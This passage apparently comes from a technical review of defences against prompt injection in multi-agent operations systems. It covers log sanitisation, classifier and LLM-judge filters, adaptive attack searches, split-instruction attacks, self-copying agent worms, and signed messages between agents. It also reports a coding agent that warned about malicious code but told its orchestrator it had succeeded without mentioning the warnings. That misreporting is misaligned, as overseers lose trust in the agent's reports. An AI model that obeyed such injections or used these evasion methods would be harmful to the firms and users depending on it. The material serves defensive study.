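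The researchers also tested whether the placeholders made the agent worse at its job. They gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve fault-finding tasks, three times each, with no attacker. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. They correctly call the difference statistically insignificant, but the test was so small that it could easily have missed a real loss of ten percentage points. On five of the twelve tasks, the agent failed every time even without placeholders, so AIOpsShield couldn't have made its results any worse there.

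The choice of tasks also favoured the defence. All twelve involved either a wrong port setting or a missing database user, and neither fault depends on what a visitor typed. Other faults do, and the defence can hide their cause. For example, if the surname O'Brien breaks a database query because a program doesn't escape the apostrophe, replacing the name with "User#12" removes the clue. A placeholder could perhaps keep a few harmless facts about the original, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation. An outsider could then control a few bits of what the agent reads, but not a whole sentence.

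### Missed endpoints, new releases and adaptive attackers

AIOpsShield's effectiveness depends heavily on coverage. It removes practically everything in the fields it covers, so in the earlier formula for a filter's leakage, $1 - cd$, $d$ is close to 1 and about $1 - c$ of attacks get through. An entry that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage in coverage because they can read the application's source code and list the places where outside text enters, while the attacker usually has to guess. The argument is reasonable if the engineers do that work. The automatic crawler finds only what a browsing session reaches. Text can also arrive by email, in an uploaded file or in a webhook from a payment company, and some errors appear only in rare conditions, such as when a disk is full. The conference version adds that some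 telemetry may have no structure that a template can capture.

A stricter design would withhold any entry that matches no template. The defender would then need templates for harmless entries too, and the agent would not see unfamiliar errors, which are often the ones worth investigating.

AIOpsShield also assumes that the defender knows an application's telemetry before the agent starts work. Koetzle and Pasquini list this as one of three conditions for the defence in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*. The other two are a predictable structure and a task that doesn't require the outsider's text. But if a programmer later rewords an error message, its template may no longer match, and a new feature may log something that no template covers. The study didn't test either case.

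This would be a constant problem at the example firm because the repair agent changes the code, and every repair could open a gap in the layer that protects the agent. The deployment service already publishes an event on the bus for each release. The firm could use that event to start a new round of markers, and keep the new version's logs from the agent until the round is complete.

The researchers didn't design an attack specifically to beat AIOpsShield. An attacker who knew about it would look for a field without a template or text that a pattern fails to match. The researchers anticipated the second approach when they designed the patterns but don't claim to have ruled it out. They also acknowledge that AIOpsShield can't stop an attacker who reaches the agent by another route, such as a malicious tool.

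An attacker can also do some harm without any text. Placeholders hide what a visitor typed, but the visitor still controls how many requests fail, where and when. A well-timed burst of errors might lead the agent to restart a healthy service. Error counts alone probably could not lead it to install a particular piece of hostile software, so the worst outcomes in the study would be much harder to achieve.

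### When the outsider's text is the evidence

The third condition on Koetzle and Pasquini's list limits AIOpsShield most. A support ticket is mostly a customer's description, and a triage agent can't act on the ticket if it sees only that User#12 sent Message#40. An error tracker such as Sentry has a similar problem, because nearly every field in its reports would need a placeholder.

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on agents that investigate intrusions, since these agents read the same kinds of records. Cleaning the logs is less likely to work for these agents, because the text an intruder sent is often the best evidence of what the intruder tried to do. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) discusses an extreme case, in which a company sets up decoy files for intruders to touch and an agent then studies the traces. If a decoy accepts changes, the intruder can write almost anything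 in it, and the investigating agent is supposed to read what the intruder wrote.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a gentler kind of cleaning on synthetic security logs. They wrapped each field in tags marking it as untrusted, then used a scrubber to replace suspicious phrases, leaving the rest of the text intact. The model analysing the logs was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now old. Across four kinds of attack and three tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 13.2%.

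The detailed results agree quite well with the study of operations agents. Plain orders to disregard instructions never got a malicious entry classified as harmless, even with no defence, but forged notes from security staff did so in 68% of cases. The tags alone reduced this to 15%, and the rate was 22% with the scrubber added, so removing phrases gave no further protection against these notes. In summaries, text that imitated the end of the log still succeeded in 27% of cases after scrubbing, down from 96%. Much of an attack can remain in the log because most of an outsider's words are kept as evidence.

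### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so both are far behind the models that companies now use. The attack worked less often on GPT-4.1 (84%) than on GPT-4o (96%), and current models may well resist it even better. There seems to be no published replication on newer models, with or without AIOpsShield. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still relies on the original result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of operations agents, notes that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents.

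Shah's test is the closest substitute. It covered eight models, which varied widely in how often they ran the planted command word for word.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any risky command |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other risky commands in 19.4% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs. The planted text therefore seems to have influenced it, although Shah identified risky commands with simple text patterns, and some of them may have been sensible steps. Claude Opus 4.6 ran risky commands in 15.6% of trials with planted text, and planted commands account for more than half of that figure. The attack may not explain the rest, because the model also ran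 risky commands in 18% of trials with harmless logs. Telling the agents to report their findings without carrying out fixes reduced the rates in the first column to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of trials.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence from more recent models in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents and ran agents on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They excluded research prototypes, so they didn't repeat the study of operations agents. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. Most of the real-world incidents involved no attacker, only an ordinary hazard that the agent overlooked. Current models can evidently still do damage when they misread the state of a system, the weakness that a false diagnosis exploits.

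The age of the models matters less for AIOpsShield's protection, because a placeholder hides the text from any model, but it may affect how much accuracy an agent loses when the logs are cleaned. GPT-4.1 failed half of the fault-finding tasks even with the full logs. A stronger agent that makes better use of small details could lose more accuracy when placeholders remove them.

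## Tests of general-purpose filters

Placeholders would leave the example firm's triage agent with too little information, so a filter for support tickets has to read ordinary prose and judge its purpose. A central filter would have to do the same for support messages, error reports and code issues. Such filters score very well on standard tests but do much worse against people trying to evade them.

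### How the filters work

The filter that needs the least computation is a trained classifier. Its developers train a small language model on many harmless texts and known attacks to give each new text a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Because a classifier needs only the text, it can run anywhere, including on an event bus.

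Classifiers can learn the wrong features from their training examples. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on real injections planted in ordinary documents. The instructions were mildly worded and asked for nothing that sounded harmful. They scored an average of 0.070 on Protect AI's classifier, and 0.005 and 0.003 on two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, so no practical threshold would have caught them. Prompt Guard 2's scores depended on how harmful the text sounded and barely on where it appeared. Surrounding the instruction with a harmless document lowered Protect AI's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. A believable support message would therefore probably help hide an injection from that classifier.

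Another approach uses a general language model as the filter. In one version, called an LLM judge, the model decides whether a text contains an injection. In others, it deletes the planted instructions and passes on the rest. This requires a model call for every item, but the filter can take into account what the reading agent is supposed to do. However, an attacker can try to steer the filter too, because it is also a language model reading hostile text.

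A rerun method repeats one of the agent's steps under changed conditions to find out whether outside text caused the agent's proposed action. It needs the agent's prompt, tools and current state, so it has to run beside the agent rather than on the bus or at the gateway.

### A simple filter with excellent scores

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put two filters around an agent's tools. Before each tool call runs, the Minimizer removes private information that the task doesn't need. The Sanitizer then rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction. Both filters are language models with a fixed prompt and no special training, and both receive the user's task.

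On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the results were as follows.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 57.7% |
| Trained classifier | 41% | 21% | 8.0% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The classifier halved the amount of ordinary work the agent completed and still let some attacks through. The Minimizer mainly prevented data theft, and it often removed details the task required, so adding it to the Sanitizer reduced useful work with no benefit. The Sanitizer alone did little damage, with completion dropping consistently on only nine tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues traced two of these drops to deleted text and seven to the agent's own mistakes.

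The Sanitizer also cut the attack success rate from 56% to 0% on τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks, from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, and from 69% to 16% on Agent Security Bench. The paper's abstract describes perfect security on all four benchmarks, which seems inconsistent with the 16% rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attacker's tools in Agent Security Bench are harmless, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

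### Flaws in the benchmarks

They also found other faults. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrite information the agent needs for its task, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. One check requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent that sends two fails even when one is right. After they corrected such faults, the undefended agent's completion rate under attack rose from 61% to 72%.

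Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 74% to 9%. The benchmark also checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, so an agent that calls every tool gets full marks. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent finishes its work, so a filter that deleted everything would appear to be a perfect defence.

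The benchmarks' most serious fault is that their attacks are weak, since most use fixed phrases or tags that a filter can easily recognise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore ran a three-stage test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. They first used AgentDojo's own attacks, then seven templates that disguise the instruction as routine metadata, and finally a language model that knew the defence and revised the attack over ten rounds.

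The Sanitizer stopped every attack in the first stage, but 30% had succeeded by the end. PromptArmor, which uses a model to find the injection and then deletes the matching text, ended with an attack success rate of 75.5%, compared with its published rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the text and so depends less on recognising particular phrases. The attacks ran for only ten rounds, so 30% is better read as a minimum.

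The Sanitizer also had access to the user's request, so it could treat unrelated instructions as suspicious. The example firm can't give it this advantage, because the repair agent has only its saved prompt and a filter on the bus would have no particular task to compare the text with.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the defence. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The main method against agents was an automated search. One language model proposed an attack, the test system ran it against the defended agent, and another model scored how close it came to succeeding. The first model then revised the best attempts, for up to 800 tries per scenario.

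This search was tested on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. An attack counts as successful in a scenario if any try works, so the search figures don't measure the chance that a single message gets through. MELON is a rerun method, and the other four filters are classifiers.

| Filter | Standard attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
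|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay as resistant if someone tuned it to a tolerable rate of false alarms. Many of the successful attack texts read like routine office notes that give a reason for one extra step, and a classifier can't reliably flag those without also flagging genuine notes. A separate reinforcement-learning attack got past DataSentinel in every case.

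MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the second run proposes the same tool calls, MELON attributes them to text in the tool results. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the attacking model's search for attack texts succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about MELON. With information about how MELON works, the attacking model found texts that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

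Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Standard attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is. They never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios, with or without Prompt Guard.

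Unlike a stranger filling in a support form, these attackers could watch the agent's actions, and their search received the classifiers' scores. The firm might also notice a stranger's dozens of failed attempts. But anyone can download an openly published classifier and practise against it in private. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. They left out CaMeL and similar designs because those agents plan before reading any untrusted text, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

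### A contest with 839 attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that put attackers closer to the stranger's position. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to manipulate a simulated email assistant. To win, an attacker's email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message. Contestants knew how the defences worked and learned which of these steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

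Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded at every step. Evading the filter seems to have made the attacks weaker. About 19% of the emails that a defence flagged made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of those that no defence flagged.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on every submission that had triggered the email tool. One of the detectors, TaskTracker, compares a model's internal state before and after it reads the email to see whether its task has changed. The last two columns come from the contest's first phase. The share of teams is for level 4, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. At that level, the attacker also had to make the assistant disclose a figure from another email.

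| Detector | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 | Teams that beat it | Average tries before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 |

The classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, did worst, and it did even worse on the second phase's attacks, which people had written to beat improved defences. The LLM judge caught 99.4% of the first phase's attacks, but about a third of the teams that tried to beat it did. A team needs only one successful attack, and a judge that stops 99.4% of attacks would still let through about three in 500.

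Combining defences helped the most. Only 17% of teams beat the combination at level 4 in the first phase, and no team beat it at any level with GPT-4o mini in the second. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of check tend to miss different attacks. However, the second phase was shorter and the organisers had changed several defences at once, so it's unclear which change mattered.

### Rerunning the agent at each step

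AgentSentry, first released in February 2026, is a more elaborate rerun method than MELON. MELON only raises an alarm, whereas AgentSentry tries to find the responsible passage, remove it and let the agent carry on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, describe the procedure, which starts each time a tool returns something:

1. AgentSentry saves the agent's state and records the action that the model proposes, without carrying it out.
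2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question: does the returned text try to control the agent, and if so, which passages do this and what action do they call for?
3. It deletes those passages and repeats both runs with the cleaned text.

Let $p(a \mid u, r)$ be the share of runs in which the model proposes action $a$, given the user's request $u$ and the returned text $r$, and let $r'$ be the cleaned text. The main measure is

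$$S = p(a \mid u, r) - p(a \mid u, r').$$

A positive $S$ means that the action depended on the deleted passages, since the user's request stayed the same. If the action found in step 2 also disappears after cleaning, AgentSentry rejects the original proposal and has the agent continue from the cleaned text. It also tracks these measures over three successive steps to catch influence that builds up slowly.

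With AgentSentry in place, no attack succeeded in AgentDojo's 949 attack cases with any of the three models tested. For each model, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends up to 0.39%. AgentSentry interfered with 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, whereas Protect AI's classifier interfered with more than 60% in the same tests. AgentSentry also made attacked runs take almost twice as long and use about twice as many model calls.

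The Sanitizer also scored zero on AgentDojo, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn against directly comparing results for defences that act at different layers. AgentDojo's standard attacks are also too weak, according to Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also ran harder tests. In 96 longer workflows, 11 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry interfered with 9 of 96 harmless ones. They also prepared 36 attacks aimed at AgentSentry's mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two still worked with AgentSentry in place. Both presented a false recipient as a plausible fact and contained no command for AgentSentry to remove, much like the false diagnoses in server logs. These 19 prepared cases are a much weaker test than a search with hundreds of tries per scenario, which raised the attack success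 rate against MELON from 0% to 89%. How AgentSentry would perform against that search is unknown.

A rerun method is also harder to apply to the repair agent, because almost everything useful the agent does depends on the ticket. If AgentSentry deletes the wrong sentence, it may also prevent a legitimate action. It is meant to leave ordinary procedures alone to avoid this, but steps for reproducing a fault can look very similar to a planted instruction.

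### Models that resist on their own

Current models are much harder to manipulate than those in most of these studies, and progress during 2026 was fast. In February, VentureBeat reported figures from a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In one setting, a single attempt against an Anthropic model succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

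According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external injection benchmark.

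The meaning of an attack success rate depends on how attempts are counted. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the Fable 5 system card, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far safer.

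A firm that uses one of these more resistant models gains much less from a classifier, which may now do more harm by blocking honest messages than good by stopping attacks. Small models have not gained as much resistance. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on techniques from their contest, and 10 worked on GPT-5.2 while 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini. This difference matters because a firm that handles many events will be tempted to have a small, cheap model read them first. These tests also mostly measure whether an agent takes an unauthorised action, so they provide less evidence about false information that misleads an agent within its assigned task.

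### Instructions split across several events

An attacker can split an instruction across several messages. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a CV with fragments in different sections, which take effect only when a screening agent combines them. Each fragment looks harmless, so a filter that examines them separately has little to detect.

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents reassemble such pieces. Their attack splits an instruction into two incomplete fragments and adds a cue to combine them, along with about 8,000 tokens of other text. An automated search refined the wording using feedback from the agent. The attack's success rate averaged 61.4% across seven models working with simulated email, GitHub and Slack. A similar search that kept the instruction whole and added no other text reached 32.8%.

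In that main comparison, both fragments were in the same long text, so a filter could have scanned them together. Lee and colleagues report that the attack also worked when the fragments came from separate tool results. These rates measure how often the agents acted on the split instruction, not how often a filter missed it. The cue may be the attack's weak point because it has to tell the agent to do something, but the search can disguise it.

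A central filter can't catch an instruction split across events by comparing every event with every other. A million events form about 500 billion pairs, and an attacker could split the instruction into three fragments instead of two. A filter placed where the agent reads only has to examine the few items the agent has brought together. Its job is still harder in longer workflows, which in the AgentSentry study included attacks that accumulated over several sources. AgentSentry's protection weakened as the instruction had to pass through more steps and combinations.

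### A million events a day

Honest messages vastly outnumber hostile ones, and this limits any filter that reads everything. Suppose the firm's bus carries a million events a day and ten are hostile. A filter catches 95% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 9.5 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so the chance that an alert is real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.00095,$$

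or about one in a thousand.

Spending a minute on each alert would take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people. If the filter blocks flagged events automatically, the firm loses 10,000 harmless messages a day. Catching every attack would add only one correct alert every two days, so these totals would barely change. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

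Most published tests are too small to show that a filter is that precise. The LLM judge in the email contest flagged none of 300 harmless emails, but its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the firm would need to see no false alarms in about 300,000 harmless events.

The trade-off looks worse with a resistant model. If 15 attempts succeed 2% of the time, each attempt succeeds roughly 0.13% of the time, and ten hostile events a day would produce about five successful attacks a year without a filter. The filter would reduce that to one every four years but raise 3.65 million false alerts a year. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attackers don't adapt to the filter, but false alerts would still far outnumber the attacks prevented.

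The same filter raises fewer false alerts if it checks only the events that reach the repair agent. Suppose 10,000 of the day's events do, including all ten hostile ones. The filter would then raise about 100 false alerts a day, and roughly one alert in twelve would be real. One person could check all the alerts in under two hours.

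## Experiments on attacks that pass from agent to agent

Even a filter placed directly in front of the repair agent mostly receives tickets that the triage agent wrote, but the filter tests described so far mostly gave an agent the attacker's own words. Since 2024, researchers have also measured how often an attack still works after one agent has read it and passed it to another.

### Self-copying prompts and an email worm

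In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an attack called Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. It targeted email assistants that search a user's stored mail for useful material whenever they draft a message. The attacker sends an email containing planted instructions, which is stored automatically. If the assistant later retrieves that email, the instructions can make the model copy them into the new draft, along with private details from other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the instructions are in the recipient's stored mail too.

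The tests of the Morris II worm used 100 emails from each of 20 employees of the energy company Enron. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails per draft, retrieving, copying and leaking all succeeded in about 20% of replies. In a simulated chain of 20 mailboxes, copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, but this test assumed that every assistant retrieved the hostile email, which is far from certain. Even when an assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included an email that opened with a bland greeting only 19.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% for one that opened with a paragraph about Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm found on public email systems.

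Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that flags output closely resembling the input. It caught every copy in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It would probably do worse at the example firm, because the triage agent often has good reason to quote a customer.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared attacks that tell each agent to copy them with attacks that don't, using chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the message history, attacks without the copying instruction struggled to get past the second agent. This limit matters less at the example firm, where the repair agent is the second agent.

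They also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. The attack reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, but the researchers had started it by overwriting one agent's instructions. The attack text also had to trick the model that rated the importance of each memory. When it didn't, the attack died out after about three turns.

Lee and Tiwari tested a defence that put the sending agent's name in front of each message, but it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. The name was accurate, but the attack had already hijacked the agent sending the message. Using both the name and a symbol that separated users' text from agents' text stopped every attack, while the symbol alone let 76% through. The attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

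### False reports between agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied systems in which an orchestrator agent assigns work to other agents and uses their status reports to choose the next step. The attacker puts a false error message in a web page or file. The agent that reads it passes the error on as its own report, and the orchestrator responds by sending the content to an agent that can run code. The attack crosses the boundary between a document's contents and an agent's reports about its own work.

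Across five set-ups, a malicious web page led the system to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials on average, and in every trial for one combination of model and set-up. Ordinary injections almost never worked. Like the false diagnoses in server logs, the false error gives the system a plausible reason to take a harmful step within its assigned task.

A single agent's behaviour was a poor predictor of how the whole system would behave. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web-page trials. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, then reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warnings. *When Child Inherits*, a 2026 study of agents that create other agents, cites a related finding that models can obey a malicious request from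 another agent after resisting the same request when it was injected directly.

### Newer models in 2026

These early experiments used models that are well out of date. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested five newer models in 2,250 trials. Its most effective attack route succeeded 82% of the time, and attacks on the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, succeeded in 40% of trials.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) is the most informative newer study for event-driven systems, because its agents never message one another directly. Each person has an assistant with a private memory, and people exchange files. The attack spreads when an assistant reads a hostile file, saves the attacker's goal to its memory and writes it into a later file, which another assistant reads. The study simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each starting with one hostile file.

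| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached one hop | Runs that reached four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

The attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that put a clean copy of the hostile text into each new file, because assistants tend to summarise the text until it no longer works. A firm that controls where its agents can send data would block that service. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. Newer models seem to make these attacks more expensive, but the Grok 4.6 search was unfinished, so it can't show that the model is immune.

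The spread was limited mostly by how rarely assistants read infected files. Assistants that read one adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. An event bus weakens this limit because it delivers each event to every subscriber.

Files also allowed the attack to persist. In one larger simulation, 22 of 30 infections traced back to a single file, some of them through other files, and that file was still infecting new readers after 41 time steps. Clearing one assistant's memory wouldn't have ended the outbreak, since the assistant could read an infected file again. Tickets and event logs could allow an attack to persist in the same way.

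*Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a classifier that checks, before an assistant saves a memory, whether the instruction came from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones. The paper also cites a September 2026 OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of OpenAI's own models. The injections copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but had no observed effect outside simulated tools.

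Code can also carry an attack. In *CARI* (2026), a hijacked coding agent left instructions in a development file, and a fresh agent that read the file left instructions for the next one. With all three models tested, the attack reached the experiment's limit of five hops. This shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one would occur. At the example firm, the repair agent's code changes can therefore bring a stranger's instructions back to another agent.

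### Fourteen routes through six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared defences at different boundaries of one system, in which six agents analyse company filings. An orchestrator assigns the work, and the others retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse data, check compliance and write the output.

The researchers defined 14 attack routes in four groups and prepared 50 attack texts for each route. Three routes start with a user's input and four with what a tool returns. Another four pass through messages between agents, and the last three manipulate how the orchestrator assigns tasks, combines results or ends the work. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The researchers ran every route on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They reported the highest of the three success rates for each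 route, so the results describe a worst case that combines different models.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters at agent boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
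| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The signed messages also carried a provenance record that listed the original agent, the task and every later contributor. The filters checked whether each message entering or leaving an agent had the expected structure, contained instructions or was too long. Rules outside the models limited each agent's tools.

Taken at face value, the table suggests that outside text and internal messages need different defences. The filters stopped most attacks through tool outputs but did not reduce the extra danger between agents, while signing did the reverse. The firm would then want a filter where the triage agent reads support messages. It would also want to check the origin of tickets where the repair agent receives them, since a central filter for incoming text would leave them unprotected.

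### Why the filters did not help between agents

These filters sat at the edge of the system and at every agent boundary, including the ones that attacks between agents had to cross, yet the success rate stayed at 31%.

One possible reason is that agents routinely send each other legitimate instructions, so a classifier strict enough to stop a hostile instruction might also stop the orchestrator from assigning work. The first agent could also reword an attack so that it looks like an ordinary request from another agent. Both explanations fit the earlier arguments about tickets, but neither fits one of the four routes, in which an agent's long output pushes the receiver's own instructions out of its context. The filter's length limit was meant to prevent this.

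Some of the unchanged figures may not be new measurements. Five results in the table match the undefended rate exactly, all in cases where a defence wasn't expected to help much. Repeated tests of language models usually differ by at least a point or two. Paul and Nandy may have reused the original figures for those cases, or the filters may not have been active on internal messages in that test. Either would explain the 31% without showing that filters between agents are useless.

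Filtering at every boundary also multiplies false alarms. The filter's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and the example workflow has 15 messages between agents. If that is the rate per message and the errors are independent, the share of harmless workflows with at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.977^{15} \approx 29\%.$$

### Why signing appeared to help so much

The drop from 31% to 2.8% is harder to explain. A signature doesn't show that the text it covers is safe, and software normally signs whatever its agent writes, including a hijacked agent's harmful output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker needs no access to the channels between agents, because the hijacked agent relays the attack through its normal messages.

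Paul and Nandy explain the drop by saying that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. That explains why signing would stop text that imitates a separate system message, but not why it would stop a hijacked agent from sending a harmful answer under its own signature. The tests may have inserted hostile messages into the channel without the sender's key, in which case they measured protection against forgery. Alternatively, the receiving agents may have used the provenance record to reject outside content. The record would then account for most of the drop, and the signature would only prevent someone from altering the record. The experiment didn't test signatures and provenance records separately.

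The 2.8% success rate is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Signing was supposed to stop three of the four routes between agents, but not the one that uses long outputs, which succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average would be $28\% / 4 = 7\%$. A rate of 2.8% is also impossible with 200 attempts, since it would require 5.6 successes, though the tests with defences may have used a different number of attempts.

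The result for all four defences together has a similar problem. Weighting each group by its number of routes gives

$$\frac{3(3.8) + 4(4.6) + 4(1.2) + 3(3.4)}{14} = 3.2\%,$$

but the stated overall rate is 4.2%. The difference is small in practice, though it is one more reason not to rely on the exact figures.

A larger concern is that the researchers fixed the attack texts in advance. They had refined the texts to get past the instructions in the agents' prompts, but not the four defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that the defences work, particularly the filters. The limits on tools should hold up better, because no wording can make an agent run a tool that the surrounding software blocks.

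Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested signatures separately from permission checks in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, a researcher agent reads documents, a validator approves or rejects a task, and an executor carries it out. They replaced the validator with a compromised version that approved everything and held the signing key. Every unsafe action went ahead, whether or not the system required a signed approval. A separate policy check stopped all of them, with or without signatures, but the policy in that comparison copied the test's labels of which tasks were unsafe. A handwritten policy that listed which actions could touch which data also stopped every unsafe action, but the researchers tested it only together with signatures.

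The test had only 60 tasks, and the same team wrote both the tasks and the policies, so perfect protection isn't surprising. The comparison is still useful because a compromised validator with a key is much like a hijacked agent whose software signs its output. Signatures still help against outsiders who don't have the key.

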